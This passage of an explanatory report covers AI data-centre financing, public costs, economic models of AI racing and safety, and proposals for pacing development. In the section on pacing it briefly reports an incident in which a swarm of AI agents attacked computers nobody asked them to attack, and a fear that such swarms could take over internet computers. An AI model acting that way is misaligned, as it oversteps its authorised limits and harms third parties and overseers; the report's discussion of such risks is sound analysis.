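3. Nvidia invests $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guarantees up to $105 billion of the value of the first 4.25 GW.
4. With the guarantee in place, SB Energy can raise the rest of the money from shareholders, banks and possibly bond investors.
5. Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for those 4.25 GW, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says could bring it as much as $200 billion of revenue.
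6. OpenAI pays its bills from sales to customers and from money it raises, which includes Nvidia's own $30 billion investment.

Huang denies that the Ohio deal is circular, and he is partly right, because Nvidia's $1.5 billion is tiny compared with the expected chip sales and most of the cash will come from lenders and OpenAI's customers. However, lenders might have charged much more or refused without the guarantee, so Nvidia is helping to create its own orders. OpenAI's Sarah Friar acknowledged that under Nvidia's earlier plan to invest $100 billion, "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". Goswami, who quotes her, also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that circular deals could supply up to 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue by 2027.

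Investors have noticed the risk. When reports in July suggested that Nvidia might guarantee up to $250 billion, its shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026).

Other suppliers use similar methods. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as part of a chip supply deal. Google backed Anthropic in July with an arrangement like Nvidia's, The Next Web reports. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $15 billion from Amazon, $20 billion from Google and $42 billion from Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips.

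### Who loses if a developer cannot pay

If OpenAI defaulted on the Ohio lease, SB Energy would first have to look for another tenant at the same rent. If it found none, it would try to sell the buildings. Nvidia would cover only the remaining shortfall. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed that a building would be worth $20 billion and SB Energy could recover only $12 billion, Nvidia would pay $8 billion. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia for anything it pays, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

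Accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. The Next Web says it backs the buildings' value rather than the rent, while Rooprai and Bautzer report that it also covers part of the lease and power payments. The size of the cap fits the second account better, because it works out to about $25 billion per gigawatt, roughly twice Bernstein's estimate for everything at a site except the racks of chips.

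The guarantee would probably cost Nvidia most in a general slump, when its chip sales would also fall and its stakes in OpenAI and SB Energy would lose value. Nvidia could still profit from the site overall. Its gross margin is roughly 70 percent, so $200 billion of chip sales would bring in about $140 billion in gross profit, more than the guarantee could cost.

SB Energy's shareholders, and then its lenders, would bear any loss above the cap. They also carry the risk during construction, because the guarantee applies only to finished buildings. BIS also singles out the contractors that design and build data centres, many of which have weak finances and depend on continued spending by hyperscalers. Private lending funds are exposed too. They have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios, and banks and insurers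 have money in those funds.

If Anthropic could not pay its cloud suppliers, they would lose money on both their contracts with the company and their shares in it. Amazon, which is owed at least $110 billion, could rent most of Anthropic's servers to other customers if servers were scarce, but it would lose heavily in an industry-wide slump.

### What railways and fibre left behind

Earlier investment booms ruined many investors but left equipment that people used for decades. *A trillion-dollar game of corporate chicken* quotes an account saying that British railway companies built duplicate lines in the 1840s, earned returns of about 3 percent and lost around 65 percent of their share value. Trains kept running on much of the track. After the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and cheap spare fibre later carried much of the growth in internet traffic.

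The telecoms boom also had circular financing. The equipment maker Lucent lent its customers money to buy its products and took heavy losses when those customers failed. In *Circular Financing*, Tunguz (2025) examines how closely Nvidia's investments resemble Lucent's loans.

The AI boom is larger relative to the economy than the telecoms boom was. Wachter and Wachter put American telecoms investment at about 1.5 percent of GDP at its peak and AI investment at 2.4 percent in 2026. The comparison is approximate because the AI figure includes spending abroad.

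AI chips will also leave behind much less of value than fibre. Fibre stays useful for decades, and its owners can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Owners can't upgrade chips this way, and newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year, compared with 7 percent for other capital. At those rates, AI equipment keeps about 6 percent of its value after ten years, and other capital about 48 percent.

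The rest of a data centre lasts longer. Computing equipment accounts for about $26.8 billion of Bernstein's $39.5 billion figure for a gigawatt site. After four years at the same two rates, the equipment would be worth about $8.5 billion and everything else about $9.5 billion. The most useful assets left after an AI bust would therefore probably be grid connections, power plants and buildings, although a new owner would need new chips to get much use from them.

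### What other people pay

Data centres can raise electricity bills even for people who never use AI. The grid operator PJM uses auctions to set the price it pays power plants to be available in a future year, and customers across the region share the cost. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26 and $329 for 2026–27. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost to data centres, including some that utilities expected but that weren't yet built. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay part of it. PJM's shortfall in the July 2026 auction suggests the pressure hasn't eased.

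New power lines are another cost. SB Energy and the utility AEP Ohio will spend at least $4.2 billion on transmission for the Ohio campus. OpenAI says the project will cover its own costs without raising other customers' bills, but that promise would be harder to keep if OpenAI stopped paying rent.

The campus will also get 9.2 GW of new gas-fired generation. If the plants run 80 percent of the time and emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which is typical of a modern gas plant, they will emit about 26 million tonnes a year, or roughly half a percent of current American emissions from energy. The federal government will own the plants, with financing from Japan, so if the tenant leaves, taxpayers could be left with generating capacity that was built for it.

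Local people get some benefits in return. OpenAI promises that an 8 GW campus will create 35,000 construction jobs through 2032 and about 2,500 permanent ones. OpenAI and SoftBank will also give $80 million to community projects. At $40 billion per gigawatt, however, the campus would cost about $320 billion, or $128 million for each permanent job. OpenAI expects the campus to use about as much water as an office building, because its cooling system will recirculate water. More than 500 local and state jurisdictions in the United States now ban or restrict data centres.

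Other companies may pay more to borrow, too. IEEE ComSoc argues that the wave of AI debt discourages borrowing by businesses outside the industry and so slows economic growth. But the BIS estimates that AI-related investment added roughly one percentage point to American growth in 2025. An economy that depends so much on one kind of spending would also suffer more if that spending stopped.

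## Does competition over compute leave less time for safety?

Competition probably leaves developers less time for safety research, though nobody has measured how much. The developer that wins the race can gain a large share of future profits, while everyone bears the danger created by its haste. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race between the United States and China would reduce the time for work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), draw resources away from safety research, and make cooperation on that research harder. Economists have turned similar arguments into models, but most of these focus more on how developers use their compute than on the race to buy it.

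### Cutting precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the teams' enmity.

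Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1

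The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, which means that dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in capability. The last two columns use the paper's formulas for teams that know more.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
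| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, danger increases with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also increases when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions, and a team that knows it is weak has to take more risks to compete. When μ is high, meaning that skill matters much more than risk-taking, every case becomes safer.

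The teams choose only once, and the model includes neither compute nor time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In this second model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the first AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

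If there are enough competitors, companies race even when they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion, a catastrophe would cost each company $150 billion whoever caused it, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. The winner can expect to lose $25 billion (50 − 75), but a company that stays out can expect to lose $75 billion. Dziuda argues in an article from her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a company may as well try to win because it suffers from the catastrophe whether or not it took part.

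Giving every company more compute always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the race either safer or more dangerous. The danger falls when there are few competitors, because they spend enough of the extra compute on safety, and rises when there are many. The number of competitors at which the effect reverses depends on things nobody can yet measure, including the value of AGI.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. It assumes that the danger falls on everyone, whoever builds AGI, so the danger doesn't affect either side's decision and only the fear of coming second is left. This conclusion is too strong if a developer's own speed adds to the danger, because slowing down would then protect the developer as well as everyone else.

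### How three developers share a danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how much that protection is worth to a developer. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the model's three developers puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers.

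Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during the period, at a speed of:

φ(F) × √(x·K)

Here K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it spends on capability research. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. The term φ(F) stands for AI's help with research, which makes the same compute ten times as productive by the end. If a developer cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent, the period lasts 22 months instead of 18.

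The danger in any month, called the hazard, is:

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

A model can do harm while it is in use (h), and training a more capable one adds a separate risk (k). Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. A year of safety research at the usual 5 percent adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts all later hazards by about 64 percent. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the chance is 75 percent. Three-quarters of H comes from roughly the last three months, when progress is fastest.

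Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also keeps each model in use for longer. At racing speed, another month reduces H by about 0.083, or the chance of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points. Two forces discourage a developer from accepting that month:

- A catastrophe would destroy all three businesses, but each developer counts only the loss of its own.
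- Arriving early improves its chance of winning a prize worth half the industry's value. A developer that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent instead of 33 percent.

With a discount rate of 3 percent a year and one rule binding all three developers, another month of delay would be worthwhile to them as a group if it reduced H by at least 0.0025. The required reduction rises to 0.0075 if each developer ignores the others' losses, and to 0.083 if they compete for the prize.

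| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

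If every developer also raised its safety share to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent in a race and 4.1 percent under a common rule.

Developers would also slow to the common pace if they all published every capability finding immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. In practice, they would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read the ones they published.

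### Which of these numbers are assumptions

Gan takes two assumptions, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that racing developers choose to use half their compute for capability research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain that choice, and how much slower developers would go under a common rule, but it can't show that competition makes real developers use that much.

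The results are weaker if the danger is smaller. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest for the prize then accounts for an average of 44 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 65 percent, though both figures depend heavily on whether Gan removes the contest before or after the other force. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, although not for exactly this scenario. If the chance under full-speed development is below about 12 percent, developers in the model would put more than half their compute into capability research even without a prize for arriving early.

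The common rule is also best only for the developers. It leaves out foreign rivals and what customers and patients would lose by waiting more than four extra years for better AI.

The 69-month figure also depends on rapid growth in compute. Each developer's compute doubles every six months, so it grows to about 2,900 times its starting level over that period. By the end, 0.06 percent of a developer's compute is more than three times what the developer used for capability research at the start. If compute didn't grow, a developer that kept to 0.06 percent would need about 76 years.

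### What happens if developers buy more compute?

Compute grows at a fixed rate in Gan's model whatever the developers do, so the model covers how they use it and leaves out the race to acquire it. But the equation for capability can show what a change in that growth would do. With a constant research share, the length of the takeoff, T, satisfies:

(e^(γT) − 1)/γ = 31.7 months

Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so γ is half the growth rate of compute. When compute doubles every six months, γ is about 0.058 a month and T is 18 months. The other rows in the table use the same starting research productivity and keep the shares for capability and safety research at 50 and 5 percent. These are new calculations from Gan's equations, because Gan's own tests of compute growth readjust the model to keep T at 18 months.

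| Compute | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much at the start, then doubling every six months | 14.4 months | 82% |
| Doubling every six months | 18 months | 75% |
| Doubling every year | 22.5 months | 71% |
| No growth | 31.7 months | 63% |

Slower growth in compute gives safety researchers more time, but it reduces the danger much less than the common rule does. Developers might also respond by putting a larger share into capability research, which would cancel some of the gain.

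The same equations can produce an arms race in compute. Suppose one of three equal developers doubles its compute at the start. It finishes 3.6 months before the others, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33 to about 40 percent. If the others then double theirs, each again has a 33 percent chance of winning, but the chance of catastrophe has risen from 75 to 82 percent.

The harm from extra compute is probably smaller than these figures indicate. In the model, progress in safety research depends on its share of compute, not the amount, so buying more chips speeds up only capability research. If more chips also helped safety researchers learn faster, the differences in risk would be smaller and could reverse.

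### When only one developer slows down

In Gan's model, restraint by one developer lowers the chance of catastrophe about a quarter as much as a common rule would. If one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three follow the rule, it falls to 6 percent. If one developer alone cuts to 10 percent, it falls to 68 percent.

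When one of three equal developers cuts back slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would have without it. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about one company's influence, because in their model competitors slow down when a company convincingly commits itself to more safety work. The commitment has to be convincing because a company that could secretly speed up again would have a reason to do so.

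OpenAI showed restraint in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

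In Gan's contest model, a two-week delay would reduce a developer's chance of winning by less than one percentage point, whereas a year's delay would halve it to 17 percent. A developer may therefore be able to pause briefly to fix a known problem without losing much of its chance of winning. OpenAI's pause doesn't show that a developer could accept the much longer delays that have most of the effect in these models.

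### Racing, pacing, or either

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that respond to each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger as long as neither company passes the threshold. Once either does, a disaster can end both companies' profits at any moment, and the risk may grow with the distance past the threshold.

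A company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Pacing means that the companies advance together along the safety threshold. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant level of risk that would make racing as costly as the actual, changing risk does.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
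| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing everywhere |

If both companies race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than it would under pacing. When the danger is smaller than this gain, even two companies that trusted each other completely would race. A company that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Slowing down is worthwhile whatever the rival does only if the danger is greater than (1 − g)α.

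When the effective hazard is between those limits, the outcome can depend on what each company expects the other to do. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of top speed, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both companies earn 16 percent more by pacing than by racing. But if a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 1.5 percent less than it would by racing too, so each company will pace only if it expects the other to slow down in response.

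Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 90 percent of top speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Greater patience also helps when the danger grows during a race. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies can't speed up safety progress themselves, so their model doesn't include the choice between safety and capability research.

Hidden models make pacing harder, because a company can race for some time before its rival finds out. Suppose companies release models four months after building them, and safety advances at half of top speed. A company that breaks its promise to pace gains a lead worth two months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. A delay of this length is realistic, because Anthropic has models it built months ago and hasn't released.

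The longest delay that still allows pacing depends strongly on the risk beyond the safety threshold. If that risk is constant, the formulas imply that raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 in the example above makes the longest delay about seven times as long. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten the actual delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more knowledge of rivals usually increases the danger. The results differ because teams in their model choose only once. A team that sees a close rival can cut its precautions, but it cannot later reward restraint or respond to cheating. Frontier developers make new decisions every few months, so the later model fits them better on this point.

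Unequal competitors may find it especially hard to slow down. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study two countries that either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both consider the catastrophe bad enough, both pause. At some levels of severity, however, the leader pauses while the country behind keeps racing, because it sees its only chance to overtake. A smaller advantage from winning makes a joint pause easier. The same logic could apply to companies, although a country has more to lose, and a company that falls behind can rent compute from a rival or change its products.

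### Can more compute pay for more safety?

Safety researchers need compute too, so the race could help them. OpenAI points out that some alignment research requires frontier models and a lot of compute, which independent researchers often can't get. A developer with twice the chips could double its safety experiments without taking compute from its other work.

How much a larger share of compute helps safety research depends on how well compute can replace time. Gan assumes that half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated compute and that the other half rises with the square root of safety's share of the developer's compute. Under this assumption, raising the share from 5 to 25 percent makes safety research only 1.6 times as fast, and raising it to 100 percent makes it 2.7 times as fast. If safety research depends more on large experiments than Gan assumes, compute could make up for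 much more of the lost time.

Moving compute to safety could still do a lot of good without delaying new capabilities. In the paper on allocating compute, Gan estimates that taking compute from customers for safety, and using more of it early, would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower.

Competition would cancel some of the benefit of better safety methods. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, making safety research 25 percent more productive reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers keep putting 50 percent of their compute into capability research. But each month of delay then prevents less harm, so racing developers raise that share to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent.

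Growth in compute can also help a developer that has waited. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a developer starting the takeoff a year late would have four times as much compute, so it could follow the original research path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. It could put the rest into safety research. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the amount of protection this would provide is unknown.

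### How much compute do developers spend on safety?

Frontier developers don't appear to publish how much of their compute goes to safety, and Gan's 5 percent is an assumption. Epoch AI divides Anthropic's compute spending for 2025 into $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving customers, with no separate amount for safety. At 5 percent, Anthropic would have spent about $600 million on compute for safety in the first half of 2026.

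OpenAI made the best-known public promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with it. Executives repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team.

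The promise was also vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team didn't know whether it meant 20 percent every year or 5 percent a year for four years. Even under the more generous reading, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute each year as the total grew. A fifth of the roughly 0.2 GW OpenAI had in 2023 was 0.04 GW, which would have been only about 2 percent of the 1.9 GW it had by the end of 2025.

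In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour added about 20 percent to the inference compute it was monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't say how much of its total compute this covered. If it covered a quarter, monitoring would use about 5 percent of OpenAI's total compute. Monitoring safeguards today's models and is separate from research into how to control future ones.

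Outside proposals would give safety a much larger share than Gan assumes. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project has suggested minimum shares of 25 percent of compute for published safety research and 70 percent for customers, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. Auditors would have trouble checking such shares, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

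### Reliable products and careless rivals

Competition can reward some kinds of safety. Customers notice outages, leaked data and agents that delete their files, and a company that avoids these problems can win business. Poor security can also slow a developer down. OpenAI wrote that tightening security on its research systems after the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that had added those protections earlier would have avoided some of the delay.

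These incentives are weakest for the dangers that matter most in the models above. Customers can't compare companies' records on a catastrophe that has never happened, and an AI system that behaves well at work may still be hard to control once it is much more capable. The market therefore gives developers good reason to make today's products dependable, but much less reason to delay a stronger system.

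A careful developer may also have a good reason to race if a careless one would otherwise win. Suppose the careful developer has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while its rival's risk is 30 percent. The overall risk is 24 percent. If the careful developer slows down enough to halve its own risk, the overall risk falls as long as its chance of winning stays above 30 percent, but rises if that chance drops lower.

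*Against racing to AGI* (2025) responds that supporters of racing underestimate its dangers, including the risk of nuclear conflict, and overestimate the benefits of winning. It argues that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, and that if fear of such an advantage is the reason to race, it is also a reason to negotiate. This argument works better against an all-out race between governments than against a race between companies that fear losing customers.

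How long a careful developer can delay depends on the size of its lead. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading country is four to eight months ahead of the next one, which would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore also calculates a common rule that limits the delay to 12 months, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. In this scenario, however, most of the possible reduction in danger would require a longer delay, and the foreign rival would have to slow down too.

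## Could the developers slow down together?

The largest developers say they want to slow down together, but nothing they signed in 2026 limits how much compute they buy or how they use it. A shared limit is possible, because large data centres are hard to hide and most of the best chips come from a few suppliers. But a government would almost certainly have to impose it, and would have to keep tightening it as developers learned to do more with the same chips.

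### What the developers have proposed and signed

Pacing means deliberately advancing AI more slowly than a developer could. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an early version in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails.

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that frontier models should have to go through technical testing, as aircraft do. Such a rule would not limit how many chips developers could buy.

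In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to control it, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The tools would provide a means of limiting compute or its use later, but the statement itself sets no limit.

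The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The statement is therefore good evidence of what many senior researchers want, but weaker evidence of company policy, especially at Google and Meta.

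Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

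1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately. It limits neither compute nor its use, but evaluators could later check whether a company was keeping to a limit.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This would restrict how they use compute.
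3. Democratic governments try to reach a similar agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training, and none of his three steps, as he outlines them, caps the number of chips. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk quickly backed his call. Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among the supporters.

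On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord has no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop AI. The audits could still make development safer, but each developer would gain as much as before by going faster.

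Amodei called the accord only "a start", and the White House is considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House seems unlikely to limit compute soon. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump backed more data centres when he unveiled the accord. Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign.

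### Calling for a slowdown while buying chips

The companies kept buying compute throughout. Anthropic agreed to buy its gas generators in the same month as Amodei's essay, and by autumn its purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion. OpenAI leased its Ohio campus four weeks before the essay and signed with TensorWave two months after it. In October, Google said it would spend significantly more in 2027.

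On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the other measures only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That plan is in tension with Amodei's essay, in which he says developers should pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

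OpenAI has taken a similar position. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July statement. OpenAI paused some training in August, and Basu reports that Altman delayed its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

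Critics see the spending as proof that the calls to slow down mean little. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter about that article, he adds that Amodei's concern was not strong enough to make him delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf thinks Amodei is right about the danger of a race to the bottom, but concludes that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself.

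On the other reading, a developer can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still refuse to stop alone. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint lowers the risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule does, which supports this reading. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that companies therefore had to coordinate.

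A developer that sincerely wants a limit and one that only claims to would both buy chips while no limit exists, so the purchases are weak evidence about motives. They matter more because they can change what the companies want later. A company that welcomes a limit in 2026 may fight it in 2028, when larger payments to suppliers fall due and it needs revenue from new models to meet them. Better evidence of sincerity would be support for a specific rule that would cost the company money, or contracts that let it postpone deliveries if such a rule came into force.

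### Caps on training runs

A government could cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A cap at 10²⁶ would have allowed most of the 2026 Claude models. It would also do little to reduce the demand for chips, because developers use most of their chips to run experiments and serve customers.

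Better training methods quickly weaken such a cap. The table shows what a developer would need for a one-month training run that produces a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. It assumes that methods become six times as efficient each year, that each H100 achieves 40 percent of its rated speed, and that a gigawatt powers 900,000 H100s.

| When | Operations | H100s needed | Power |
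|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 107 MW |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 18 MW |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,700 | 3 MW |

To hold capability steady, the government would have to cut the cap sixfold every year, and each lower cap would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a 107-megawatt site in satellite images, but after two years the same run would need only about 3 MW and could take place in a small building or go unnoticed among the other jobs at a large site. If methods improve only 1.9-fold a year, the run would still need about 30 MW after two years, so inspectors would have more time.

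Checking a cap also requires access to the developer's records, because outsiders can estimate how many chips a site holds but can't see which model the chips are training. The rules would have to define what counts as one run. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the cap by training a model in several stages, or by training it on a larger model's answers and leaving out the compute used to produce them.

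### Caps on total capacity

A limit on the total compute a developer may use would directly restrain the race to buy compute, and outsiders can check compliance more easily. Epoch AI already makes rough estimates of compute from satellite images and permits, and government inspectors could make better ones from electricity meters and chip makers' delivery records.

Finding out who uses the chips is harder than locating the data centers, because developers rent so much of their compute. A regulator would need the cloud companies' contracts as well as a list of data centers. Otherwise, a developer that had reached its limit could rent more compute through another firm.

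A cap set in gigawatts would allow more computation as chips improve. A cap set in H100 equivalents would avoid that problem, but developers would still find methods that get more out of the same compute.

However, they would probably find them more slowly with fewer chips for experiments. A cap on total capacity would therefore slow the progress that undermines it, which a cap on individual training runs would hardly do. The benefit for safety might still be modest, as it was in Gan's equations when compute stopped growing.

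### Reports of large clusters

A reporting rule does not by itself limit how much compute companies build. Biden's order required companies to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take roughly 100,000 H100s and about 110 MW of power. Governments could check the reports against grid connections, building permits and chip sales.

The small sites that OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for would be far below that threshold. A useful rule would have to set a lower one, and keep lowering it as developers learned to train good models with fewer chips.

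Reports could also slightly reduce the pressure to race. Developers now judge one another partly by targets for data centres that may never be built, and verified figures would give them more reliable information to respond to. But a report on a cluster doesn't reveal the models on it, and hidden models make pacing harder to sustain, so reports would need to cover models too.

### Limits on research

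Limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research comes closest to what Gan's common rule does. It is the hardest limit to check, because training a model and serving customers can look alike. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers, much as it does for customers. AI agents that do research also run as ordinary inference. To tell these uses apart, an evaluator would have to see who requested the work and what happened to the results.

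Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic has also removed important evidence from METR's published assessment, so outsiders may learn little from evaluators who depend on the company's permission.

A percentage limit would also weaken as developers bought more chips. If a developer cut its research share from 50 to 25 percent while its total compute tripled every year, within eight months it would have as much research compute as before, along with better methods. A limit on the amount of research compute would stay effective for longer. Combined with cluster reports and evaluators who answer to a regulator, such a limit is probably the most promising of these options, though also the most intrusive.

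### Competition law

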